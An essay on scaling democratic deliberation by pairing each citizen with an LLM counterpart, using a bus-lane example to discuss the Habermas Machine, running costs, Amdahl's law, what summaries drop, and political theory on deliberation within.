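# Scaling public deliberation by having each person argue with an AI system

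## The idea: many private arguments in place of one public one

Public deliberation is the giving, hearing and weighing of reasons about a shared question before a group decides it. Juries, town meetings and citizens' assemblies all deliberate. In a citizens' assembly, some 50 to 200 residents chosen by lottery study an issue together and write recommendations. Voting and opinion polling differ because they only count what people already think. In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, McKinney and Chwalisz (2025) say that deliberation requires people to give reasons for what they want the group to do and to listen attentively and respectfully to everyone else's reasons.

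Both requirements take time, and only one person can speak at once in a conversation. Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political theorist, worked out the arithmetic in *The Chairman's Problem* (1961). A chairman who wants to treat everyone equally divides the length of the meeting by the number of participants and gives each person that much time to speak. In a three-hour meeting, twelve people get fifteen minutes each, which de Jouvenel thought might be enough. With 300 people, each gets 36 seconds, and with 10,000, about one second. Lengthening the meeting doesn't solve the problem, because giving 10,000 people fifteen minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than three months of talking round the clock, and everyone would have to sit through the other speeches.

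Connecting people over a network does not solve this. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984) that electronic means might remove distance, but "the limits set by time are inexorable". Staffing is another limit. *Reason Against the Machine* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2021), a review of platforms for mass online deliberation, cites an estimate of one human moderator for every 20 users, so those 10,000 people would need 500 moderators.

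James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, gave the wider difficulty its usual name, the trilemma. He wants a democratic process to have mass participation, political equality (everyone's voice counts the same) and actual deliberation, but familiar institutions achieve only two of the three. Tessler and colleagues give an example of each failure in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* A large-scale vote includes everyone equally, but hardly anyone studies the question, since one vote among millions gives them little reason to. An online forum is open to all and full of argument, but organised interests and people with time to spare can dominate it. A deliberative poll, which Fishkin invented, surveys a random sample before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. It does well on equality and deliberation but leaves out nearly the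 whole population.

The trilemma is a generalisation about existing institutions, and nobody has proved that it must hold, so people keep looking for a way round it. Fishkin's own attempt, with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, was Deliberation Day. As Fishkin and colleagues recall in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, the whole country would meet in many small groups a few weeks before a national election. The plan involves more people by adding conversations while keeping each one small.

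Computer engineers call the same approach horizontal scaling. When a website outgrows its server, they add more servers and divide the visitors among them, rather than buying one bigger machine (vertical scaling).

Public argument can be scaled up by holding many separate conversations, each with as few as two parties. Organisers could pair residents with one another, but someone would have to find a time that suits both members of each pair, and neither may know the best arguments against what they both believe. The proposal is instead to have each participant argue with software, today a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI, trained on text, that runs chatbots. All these conversations can run at the same time. Scott Page, who studies collective intelligence at the University of Michigan, calls this a change in the "physics" of group decisions. He writes in *Everyone, everywhere, all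 at once* that people in different places can now speak simultaneously within one deliberation. Software can take in thousands of speakers at once, whereas a human chairman can't follow even two for more than a few seconds.

In de Jouvenel's meeting of twelve, each member speaks for fifteen minutes and listens for two hours and forty-five minutes. Members hear one another's reasons while they listen, even though that time seems wasted if the aim is to record everyone's views. A private session keeps the speaking but removes the listening, so other people's reasons have to reach the participant some other way.

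### One participant's evening

Suppose a town of 40,000 is deciding whether to replace the parking along one side of its main street with a bus lane. Denise owns a hardware shop on that street and opposes the plan. At a public meeting she would get two minutes to speak, if the meeting didn't run out of time before her turn.

Instead she opens a link on her phone after closing up. She reads a short briefing with the council's traffic figures and the main arguments on each side, then rates her support for the lane as 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The counterpart asks why. She types that her customers come by car because nobody carries a bag of cement onto a bus. The counterpart grants the point about cement and asks how much of her trade is in things that heavy. She has never worked it out, but guesses maybe a fifth.

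The software then presents the other side's case, that the evening bus takes 25 minutes to cross town and carries mostly hospital staff who can't afford to park. Denise answers that the delay is at the junction by the bridge, and that a lane outside her shop wouldn't reduce it. The briefing didn't mention the junction. After twenty minutes she still opposes the plan, but she has realised that what she really needs is a loading bay, and she moves her mark to 3. The software drafts a paragraph with her position and reasons. She cuts a sentence that makes her sound keener on buses than she is, and approves the rest.

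Three thousand of her neighbours could do the same that evening without waiting for a turn. Their approved paragraphs then go into a synthesis, which combines the separate conversations into a common picture or statement. Denise's point about the junction might be the most useful one anyone makes, but it helps her neighbours only if there is a return path, a route by which one participant's reasons reach the others. Without one, residents argue with the AI system but never hear from each other. They might read Denise's point in a summary, or their own AI counterparts might raise it as an objection.

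### Opponent, questioner, interviewer

Denise's counterpart played three roles in twenty minutes, and a designer could build a system around any one of them. An opponent argues the other side, as the software did with the hospital staff. A questioner takes no side and probes the participant's reasoning, as it did with the cement. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar et al., 2025) presents a "Socratic" LLM of this kind, built for deliberation among people who need not be online at the same time. An interviewer only tries to record a person's view fully and accurately.

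There is a little evidence that interviewing matters, though it sounds like the least important of the three. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, ran a public platform on which AI agents write opinions in their users' names. They compared opinions that the agents wrote from stored notes with opinions written after an interview on the topic. Within a deliberation, the opinions from interviews were less alike, averaging 0.649 on a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, against 0.745 for those from notes. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, compared with 766 from notes, and the users who sat for an interview may differ from the rest. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if interviews bring out more of what is particular to each person.

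An opponent gives the participant the most to weigh, but also the most reason to defend their existing view. An interviewer hardly pushes at all but offers no new reasons, so a process made only of interviews is closer to a very good survey than to deliberation. The roles overlap in practice. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that adds missing arguments to conversations between people and introduces each one with "Have you considered". The bot supplies arguments as an opponent would but phrases them as a questioner would. People's reactions may depend as much on the phrasing as on the arguments, so it is risky to assume that a result for one role applies to another.

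### What the proposal is not

Several existing tools also use software to bring more people into public decisions, and it is easy to mix them up with this one.

Polis is the best-known platform of this kind. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's, and the software sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*). In Bowling Green, Kentucky, about 2,000 of 65,000 residents took part in 2018. Nobody on Polis has to explain a vote or answer an objection, so McKinney and Chwalisz consider the platform, on its own, closer to opinion mapping than to deliberation.

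With AI moderation, people still hear each other and take turns speaking in a group, but software replaces the human moderator. Fishkin and colleagues tested a Stanford platform of this kind with nearly 1,000 people in 104 groups. About ten participants meet by video while the software manages a queue of 45-second turns and prompts quiet participants to speak.

AI delegates deliberate in a person's place. A Habermolt agent can join a deliberation while its user is absent, or even unaware of it, and the user can correct the record afterwards. In the proposal here, the person makes their own arguments and the AI system takes only the other side.

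### Who is behind it

The idea has no single author. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) lists interactive conversation and individualised participant experiences among the ways AI might improve the tools that institutions use to consult the public. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has imagined AI opening deliberation to whole populations. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) makes the fullest recent case. It proposes that people work through a contentious topic in one or a few rounds of reflection with an LLM, while other software summarises the contributions and keeps them civil. Adding a participant would then cost computing time, which keeps getting cheaper, whereas a conventional assembly has to pay for staff and rooms.

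They also set a limit that is in tension with the promise of speed. They argue that deliberation is slow by nature, and that AI should remove the effort of getting information but not the work of weighing it. By that standard, AI could cut the waiting in de Jouvenel's meeting but not the thinking. It is less clear how they should judge a counterpart that hands Denise her best counterargument ready-made.

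Working versions exist, mostly as research. *DeliberationBench* (2026) comes close to the basic idea. In it, people held 4,088 one-to-one conversations with six LLMs on questions from earlier deliberative polls, so that researchers could compare the opinion changes from the conversations with those from the polls. *Agora* (2026) uses AI personas for a related purpose, to let people practise finding consensus.

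Builders disagree about how much software should take part in the reasoning. One exchange on this appears in the comments on *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong post explaining Google DeepMind's system of that name, which drafts group statements from opinions that people write privately. A commenter who posts as David H. worried that such projects would end up replacing the human effort that produces understanding. Another commenter, who was building a deliberation tool with Sofia Vanhanen, mostly agreed and described a rule for avoiding this: "keep 100% of the object-level reasoning human-generated". Software could help people find their way around a discussion, point to places that need attention, or match people who are likely to make progress together, but it would not supply arguments. Denise's session breaks this rule at least twice, with the hospital staff and with the drafted paragraph.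 A tool that followed the rule might instead have introduced her to a nurse who takes the bus.

David H., who was also working on a tool, replied that discussions tend to turn into fights over conclusions, and that some structured reflection beforehand could help because without an audience or anyone's judgment people are "less defensive and more open to reviewing their mental models". This is plausible. If it also holds when people argue with an AI system, it is a strong argument for the whole proposal, since a private session would then be better than a public meeting in one respect as well as cheaper. But his example was solitary writing, like drafting an academic paper before a debate. Whether people feel judged by a system that answers back would need to be tested, and neither commenter offered any data.

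Denise's neighbours can't see her lose an argument with the software, which should make it easier for her to give ground. But if the software is set up to oppose her, she may become defensive, and people who spend twenty minutes defending a position may leave more attached to it. Whether this happens is one question the evidence has to settle.

Another is manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, suspects that AI-processed deliberation would hand power to whoever controls the algorithm, picks the participants and sets the terms of debate. A human chairman can also be dishonest, but he has to act in front of the room, while nobody else hears a private session with an AI. Bias is also more serious in a copied model than in a person, because three thousand copies all lean the same way,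 while many of the prejudices of three thousand human partners would cancel out.

The last worry would remain even if the operator were honest and the model truthful. The counterpart chooses which objection to raise first, which of Denise's remarks to pursue and what words to put in the draft, so it helps form the reasoning it is supposed to test. On Habermolt, where the agents wrote without their users, Low and colleagues found a deliberation in which 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. People who are present can push back, but they may not think to. A commentary in Communications of the ACM warns that people who assume an AI's statements are neutral may be less likely to examine them critically. Denise caught the sentence that made her sound too keen on buses. It would have been harder for her to notice if the software had suggested a reason early in the conversation and she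 had later come to think of it as her own.

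## How the parallel process works and what it saves

Denise's twenty minutes on her phone come in the middle of a longer process. Somebody at the council had to write the question and the briefing before she opened the link, and somebody must then process three thousand paragraphs like hers. Enríquez and colleagues divide online deliberation into four stages: collecting people's input, prompting them to reflect on it, a structured exchange with others, and synthesis. They add that real platforms merge, reorder or repeat these stages.

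In full, the process has six steps.

1. The software takes down the participant's position, as a rating and as reasons in her own words. The rating gives the organisers a baseline for measuring change, and the reasons give the counterpart something to answer.
2. The organisers' rules set the counterpart's stance and sources. One simple rule is to oppose anyone who rates the bus lane below 4 or above 6 and only to question the people in between. For sources, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes two options, a balanced set of documents that somebody has vetted or a live web search. Both camps can inspect the vetted set beforehand, which seems worth its narrowness, since any slant in the model or its sources reaches every conversation.
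3. The exchange runs. Each time Denise sends a message, the software gives the model its instructions, the briefing and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next reply. It stops after a set time or number of turns, or when she has nothing to add.
4. The software drafts a summary of her view, and she corrects it.
5. A synthesis combines the approved summaries.
6. The organisers return the result to participants, who criticise it, and the software revises it.

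Experience on Habermolt, the platform where AI agents file opinions for their users, suggests that hardly anyone would do the fourth step if it were optional or left for later. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had filed an opinion had ever revised one, although the platform sent a weekly email with something to review. Denise would probably be more likely to do the step, because those users were absent when their agents wrote, but the safest time to ask her is before she closes the page.

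### Replies from a stored list

Software that argues with people is older than LLMs. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that tried to persuade meat eaters to eat less meat without interpreting what they typed. The researchers first asked 40 meat eaters for their reasons and sorted most of the 111 answers into six common ones, such as taste and nutrition. They then collected counterarguments from meat eaters and vegetarians, and had other participants vote for the ones that made their point best.

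The bot ran on Facebook Messenger. It first asked whether the person would consider cutting down, on a five-step scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would", and whether they worried more about their health or about animals and the environment. Then it presented twelve counterarguments, one at a time, and the person chose agree or disagree. After a disagreement the bot asked "Why?", stored the answer, sometimes after asking for a longer one, and moved on to the next counterargument. At the end it repeated the opening question.

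A matched version of the bot used only arguments about the concern the person had picked, while a baseline version split its twelve arguments evenly between the two concerns. Fifty people talked to each. Willingness to eat less meat rose by an average of 0.64 of a step with the matched bot and 0.20 with the baseline. A second pair of bots, with another fifty people each, also asked "Why do you eat meat then?" whenever somebody agreed with an argument. This irritated people, and the average gains were smaller, at 0.44 and 0.10. Ten of the hundred people who used a baseline bot became less willing, compared with none of the hundred who used a matched bot.

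In the first pair, people disagreed with about three and a half of the twelve arguments whichever bot they had. The matched arguments were apparently more relevant to each person but no more believable. The study was small and measured stated intentions minutes after a dozen messages, so it is weak evidence of what people went on to eat. The bot was also built to persuade and had no arguments in favour of meat. Still, it had a measurable effect using the answer to one multiple-choice question, and an LLM can learn far more than that about a person in ten minutes.

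The advantage of a stored list is that the organisers can read everything the bot could say before anyone talks to it. They should also check that the arguments are true, which Chalaguine and colleagues didn't do with their crowdsourced arguments. But such a bot could only save Denise's remark about the junction by the bridge and move on to air pollution. An LLM can ask how long the buses wait there, and can work out that a delay at the bridge weakens the case for a lane outside her shop. The organisers can't vet its replies in advance because they don't know what she will type. They can regain some control by giving the LLM a vetted list of arguments to choose from and rephrase, and by reading a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

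### The Habermas Machine

The best-studied system for the synthesis step is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments using the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. The groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions averaged 65 words.

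The algorithm then goes as follows.

1. An LLM reads the opinions and writes a batch of candidate group statements, 32 for example.
2. A second model, the reward model, takes one person's opinion and one candidate and predicts how strongly that person would agree. Doing this for every candidate gives a predicted ranking for each member of the group.
3. The software holds an election with the predicted rankings as ballots, and a winner comes out.
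4. The participants rank a handful of such statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the one that comes top.
5. The first model writes new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner. The simulated election and the real vote both run again, and the participants say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

All this takes about fifteen minutes per question.

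The voting rule can change which statement wins. Suppose five residents have three candidate statements about the bus lane: build it, keep the parking, or build it with loading bays. Two residents rank them build, bays, parking. Two rank them parking, bays, build. The fifth ranks them bays, build, parking. The loading bays come last on first choices, with one vote, but three of the five residents prefer them to a plain lane and three prefer them to parking. The Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that suits this job, always elects an option that beats each rival head to head, as the bays do here. It has a further procedure for when preferences run in a circle. It also keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all of them. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election mattered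 most for how strongly people endorsed the result.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. That margin is modest, and professional mediators might have done better. The difference in speed was larger, since the machine took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

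The groups also moved closer together. Agreement was measured as the gap between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. After a session with the machine, the score rose by about eight points on average, and in the first set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement, and agreement didn't change, so something about the mediated statement brought the groups closer. The effect may not depend on the AI, though, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

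The system gave minority opinions at least proportional weight, which addresses the concern that it might simply favour the majority. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. People's own views still shifted towards the majority more often than away from it.

The participants wrote to the system and never to one another. Mediators call this a caucus, in which the mediator talks to each side in a separate room and then makes a proposal. Each participant learned about the other four only from the group statements. Nobody heard from experts, and the system didn't check facts, so if all five participants were misinformed, the group statement could be well written and still repeat their errors.

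The machine produced these results with versions of Chinchilla, a model that was already dated when the paper came out. Later work has mostly tested or questioned the idea of a single endorsed statement. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues kept the Schulze election but let users' agents write the candidate statements and cast the ballots. They compared the winners with statements from nine other methods across ten deliberations, using two LLMs as judges. The most practical statements came from a single request to one LLM with an instruction to be specific. They scored 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5 for actionability with the two judges, against 2.2 and 1.5 for the election winners. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can be close to everyone's view or definite enough to act on, but not fully both. The size of this trade-off is unclear because the judges disagreed. One judge rated the specific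 statement as representing users better than a common baseline in 26% of comparisons, and the election winner in 62%. The other judge's figures were 87% and 93%.

Another objection is that endorsement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) identifies a common demand in several critiques of the machine, that participants be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. For example, Denise might happily endorse a statement about "balancing the needs of all road users" without ever finding out what happened to her point about the junction.

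### Ten thousand people in ten minutes

If eight people share an hour of discussion equally, each gets 7.5 minutes to speak. With groups of that size, 10,000 people need 1,250 rooms and 1,250 facilitators. If all 10,000 instead chat individually with an AI system at the same time, they have about 1,667 hours of conversation in ten minutes.

Private chats should be compared with the 1,250 groups of eight, not with de Jouvenel's single three-month meeting, because the groups also run side by side and would all finish in an hour. Most of the gain in throughput (how many people can complete a full exchange of reasons in a given time and at a given cost) comes from splitting up the meeting, which needs no AI. Private chats add a smaller gain because nobody has to find an hour that suits eight people or recruit facilitators, although an automated moderator like Stanford's would also remove the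 need for facilitators. Each participant also gives ten minutes instead of sixty, which saves 8,333 hours across 10,000 people.

Nearly all of those hours are spent listening. A member of the group speaks for 7.5 minutes and listens for 52.5. In the chat, a participant who does half the talking speaks for five minutes, which is less than she would in the group.

The running cost depends on how much text the LLM reads and writes. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and charge more for output than for input. This estimate assumes ten exchanges in ten minutes. The software resends the instructions and briefing each time, which at roughly 3,000 tokens makes 30,000. The growing conversation adds about 10,000 and drafting the summary another 5,000, bringing the input to 50,000 tokens when rounded up. The replies are short, but companies also charge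 for reasoning that the user never sees, so the estimate allows 5,000 tokens of output. The prices below come from OpenAI's list for developers and from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One chat | 10,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0075 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.15 | $1,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.60 | $6,000 |
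| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.75 | $7,500 |

These figures are probably too high, because most of the input is repeated text, and both companies give a large discount on text they have stored from an earlier request. OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for it.

By comparison, 1,250 facilitators at $30 each for the hour would cost $37,500. Paying participants $15 an hour would add $150,000 for the groups and $25,000 for the chats. Even with the most expensive model in the table, the computing costs less than a third of what the participants' time does. Cheaper models would save little more. Enríquez and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality falls roughly tenfold a year. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, to 20 cents per million tokens of input, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). GPT-6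 Luna now costs half that, and another tenfold fall in its price would save the organisers of this process less than $70. Their main expenses are finding 10,000 willing people, helping the ones who can't manage the software, and paying staff to do the parts that don't run in parallel.

### The parts that can't run side by side

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made a point in 1967 about machines with many processors that applies just as well to town councils. If a fraction *p* of a job can be split among *N* workers and the rest can't, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

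1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

However large *N* becomes, the result can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose the organisers need 40 hours to settle the question and write a briefing that both camps accept, 40 hours to check the synthesis, and 20 hours for the council to hear the result and decide. These steps happen one after another and take 100 hours in total. The conversations would take another 1,667 hours if the software held them one at a time, so the whole process would take 1,767 hours and *p* is about 0.943. Holding all 10,000 conversations at once makes that stage 10,000 times faster but the whole process only 17.6 times faster, and even a million processors would not raise that figure above 17.7.

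The saving is smaller when the comparison is with ordinary small groups. If the rest of the process takes 100 hours, replacing one-hour groups with ten-minute chats cuts the total from 101 hours to 100 hours and ten minutes, a saving of less than one per cent. The 100 hours are assumed, and a council would spread them over months, but any plausible figure would give a similar result. Shortening the conversation does almost nothing to speed up the decision. The case for private chats has to rest on who can take part, what they must give up to do so, and whether the conversations are any good.

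An LLM could cut some of the fixed hours, since it can draft a briefing in a minute. But it can't settle whether to ask "Should we build the bus lane?" or "How do we get hospital staff home faster?", and that choice shapes much of the deliberation that follows. People who expect to lose under one wording will object to it, as they are entitled to do.

Checking, by contrast, takes more work as more people take part. If 10,000 people each approve a paragraph of 65 words, the length of the opinions people wrote for the Habermas Machine, one person reading 240 words a minute would need 45 hours to read all 650,000 words. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up by several of the machine's builders, treats this as an unsolved problem. It argues that a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions is already hard to evaluate, since a reader can't easily tell whether the model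 invented some of them, and that a system that only seeks a large group's endorsement may produce a short, bland statement. Its suggestions include having a second AI system criticise the first one's summary, since earlier research found that such critiques help people spot more flaws.

A quicker remedy is to read a random sample. Reading 400 paragraphs takes under two hours and shows how common any view is to within about five percentage points, which is enough to catch a summary that misstates the most common views. But Denise's paragraph has only a 4% chance of being among the 400, so sampling does almost nothing to protect a point that only one person made.

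### What the hub leaves out

In a full discussion, every participant can hear every other, so *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1) links, counting each direction separately. A group of eight has 56. Ten thousand people would have 99,990,000, which nobody could use because each person would have 45 hours of reading. Splitting the 10,000 into groups of eight keeps 70,000 links, fewer than one in a thousand, and people hear only the reasons given in their own group.

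A hub needs only *n* links, one from each participant to the centre, which is why the parallel process takes so few resources. But if 10,000 participants only send their views to the centre, none of them hears what the others said. Adding a return link for each participant brings the total to 20,000, which is still very small, but participants then receive only what the summary includes.

How much a group statement compresses people's opinions depends heavily on the number of participants. The Habermas Machine turned five opinions of about 65 words each into a statement averaging 126 words, more than a third of their combined length. For 10,000 people, a statement of that size would be more than 5,000 times shorter than the input, with about an eightieth of a word per participant. The real loss would be smaller, because a summary can be longer and many people say the same thing. But some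 content has to be left out, and rare views are likely to be dropped first.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 LLMs summarise them in batches of 10 to 300. The researchers scored the summaries with a model they had trained on 3,600 human judgments. Scores improved up to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. Summaries of 300 opinions were no worse than summaries of 100, but the models evidently made little use of the extra 200.

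The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. On tariffs, the summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Opinions that software had picked out as unusual in content were also represented less well, by 0.03 to 0.04, compared with a difference of at most 0.002 for people picked at random. These gaps are small, and the scoring model agrees only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), but the gaps go in the expected direction for nearly every model. The people who felt they were in a minority were mostly not the ones with unusual opinions, and the two groups overlapped by less than 10%. Someone like Denise, whose point about the junction is unusual,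 may think it is obvious and so not know to insist on it.

This matters more to a decision than the averages suggest. Leaving one person out of a count of who favours the lane barely changes the result, but a single correct remark about where the buses get stuck can matter more than a thousand repetitions of something everybody knew. A summary that weights points by how often they come up is therefore a poor way to pass on discoveries, though it works well for measuring opinion.

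*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* proposes merging people's views in layers instead of all at once. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the Habermas Machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then merge the tables' statements in ten clusters of ten, and finally merge the ten cluster statements into one. Participants could inspect the statement at every layer and see where their points dropped out. Ten thousand people would need four layers instead of three, which would take an hour at fifteen minutes a layer. Each further tenfold increase in participants would add fifteen minutes.

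The paper proposes this as a direction for research and reports no results for it. The process shares a weakness with electoral districts. If one resident in ten cares about wheelchair access, and they are spread evenly, one to a table, each could lose the argument nine to one, and the final statement would leave out something that 1,000 people had said. If the same 1,000 people sat together, they would fill a hundred tables and win at all of them. The machine's tendency to give minorities extra weight after critiques would help, but we can't assume that it would last through four rounds. A point with an 80% chance of getting through each round has a 41% chance of getting through all four.

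The return path could skip the summary. The software could show each participant five paragraphs by other people, chosen at random or because they differ from her own. Reading them would take less than a minute and a half and create 50,000 links between residents, not many fewer than the small groups had. This might not produce agreement, since people in the Habermas Machine control experiment who read each other's opinions without a mediated statement came no closer to it. But a return path might also help people understand the question better, which the experiment didn't test.

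The other option is to have the counterpart pass reasons on. Once Denise has mentioned the junction, the software could put it to everyone who supports the lane, as an objection they have to answer. Her remark would then reach more people than it would at any public meeting. But most of the residents who chatted the same evening will have finished by the time she types it, so this needs a second round, which is another step that can't run in parallel. Somebody also has to check whether the buses really do get stuck at the bridge before the software repeats her claim to thousands of people.

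## Political theory: whether arguing with a machine is deliberation

If Denise's twenty minutes with the software already counted as deliberation, the organisers could justifiably leave out the return path. Political theorists debated a version of this question about twenty years before LLM chatbots existed, when they disagreed about how much deliberation can happen inside one person's head.

### Deliberation within

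In *Reflective Democracy*, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that millions of people who can't all meet could do much of their deliberating in their imaginations. He called this "democratic deliberation within". A citizen imagines herself as various people she has heard or read about, such as a nurse at a bus stop after a late shift, and asks what each would say about a proposal. Nobody has to take turns speaking, so the method works as easily for a nation as for a town.

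Applied to automated counterparts, the argument goes like this:

1. Most of the change of mind that deliberation produces comes from private reflection on good information, before the group starts talking.
2. A session with an automated counterpart can prompt that kind of reflection.
3. So these sessions can do most of the work of deliberation, for any number of people.

The evidence for the first premise comes from one citizens' jury. In January 2000, Australian jurors considered what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through a rainforest beside a coral reef. In the information phase they visited the road, heard briefings and questioned witnesses, and then they held their formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the discussion.

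Landemore and Mercier (2012) report in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* that jurors who had feared for the reef were much less worried halfway through the information phase, and that jurors who had worried about tourism and access for remote towns were largely reassured too. In the formal discussion, only one attitude changed by a similar amount, the fear that any decision about the road would leave the juror worse off. Three quarters of the jurors rated discussion as the least important reason for changing their minds.

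This evidence is weaker than it looks. The jurors talked to one another throughout the information phase, over lunch and tea and while choosing questions for the witnesses. Nobody recorded these conversations, which may have caused some of the change that Goodin and Niemeyer credit to reflection. Landemore and Mercier add that the questionnaire presented the phase to jurors as information, which may have affected what they credited for the change. The information phase also came first, when the jurors had the most to learn, and a single jury can't show what would have happened if the order had been reversed.

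Goodin and Niemeyer reply to the point about lunch and tea that the road had been a public controversy for years, so if casual talk were enough to change people's minds, it should have changed the jurors' minds long before. Landemore and Mercier answer that serving on a jury gave people a new reason to listen. They cite research in which people reasoned better on their own when they expected to defend their views to others.

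That answer also bears on the second premise, because Denise doesn't expect to defend her views to anyone. The council could restore some of the motive by telling her that neighbours will read her paragraph, but she would then lose some of the privacy meant to keep her from getting defensive. She also doesn't get to visit the road or cross-examine people who know about it, as the jurors did in their first phase. She and the software could only discuss the junction by the bridge, which a jury could have gone to see.

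A further difficulty is that the counterpart presents the hospital staff's case ready-made, whereas in Goodin's exercise Denise has to work out for herself what the nurse would say. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) borrows the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between tools that leave people more capable once they put them away, as practice with an abacus improves mental arithmetic, and tools that leave them less capable. A counterpart that asks Denise who rides the evening bus is probably the first kind. One that tells her could be the second, though only a test of what she can do afterwards would show it.

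Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Goodin and Niemeyer themselves think that group discussion also serves to make the result democratically legitimate, and private reflection doesn't replace that. Niemeyer has also come to put more weight on the group, and in *How Deliberation Happens* he endorses Simone Chambers's remark that humans are "poor monadic reasoners but not poor group reasoners".

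### Better against an opponent

If the purpose of reasoning is to find the truth, it is puzzling that people are worse at it alone. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber suggest that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people.

Landemore and Mercier start from the fact that speakers can gain by misleading listeners. Listeners protect themselves by judging how far to trust the speaker and by checking whether a message fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust enough can still persuade them with an argument, which starts from things they accept and shows that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. Reasoning therefore has two functions, to produce arguments and to evaluate other people's. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already thinks, is a serious fault in someone trying to find the truth alone,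 but it is useful to an advocate. When two advocates disagree, each finds the best case for one side and looks for flaws in the other, which Landemore and Mercier call a division of cognitive labour.

The best-known evidence comes from logic puzzles. The Wilson Quarterly (2011), summarising the theory, describes a study in which people answered about 10 per cent of a hard logic test correctly on their own and 80 per cent in groups. But once somebody has explained the answer to a logic puzzle, the others can see that it is right. Landemore and Mercier cite studies that found similar benefits where there is no single right answer but some arguments are better than others. A dispute over parking includes questions like that, such as whether a lane would speed up the buses. It also depends on how much shopkeepers' convenience should count against passengers', and answers to that question can't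 be marked right or wrong.

Philosophers have also questioned the evolutionary story. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* objects that Mercier and Sperber assume, without properly arguing for it, that people benefit from convincing others of whatever they themselves already believe. The paper then argues that this assumption is false. The objection may be right, but it does little to weaken the case for automated counterparts. That case depends on people reasoning better against opposition, which could be true whatever the evolutionary reason for it.

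If this is true, a counterpart would be most useful to people who seldom meet an opponent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that like-minded people tend to end up with more extreme versions of their views after discussing something, partly because nearly all the arguments they hear are on one side. Denise would run this risk if she only discussed the bus lane with the other shopkeepers on her street. She would also run it if she thought about the issue alone, since the arguments she can think of are limited too. Landemore and Mercier say the remedy is arguments that answer one another, which matters at least as much as having more information. An LLM can provide such arguments at any hour.

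Whether the exchange then counts as deliberation depends on the definition, and Mercier and Landemore, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, give an unusually exact one. An activity is deliberative to the extent that people use reasoning to gather and evaluate arguments for and against a proposition. Deliberation between two people needs a loop:

1. Person A makes an argument from her own opinion.
2. Person B examines it from a different opinion.
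3. B uses reasoning to make an argument in response.
4. A examines that argument from her opinion.

Two actors who memorise and perform a transcript of a deliberation are not deliberating, because they are reciting the arguments from memory rather than reasoning. A listener who uses the other person's arguments only to prepare rebuttals is not deliberating either, because an argument must have a genuine chance of influencing the person who hears it.

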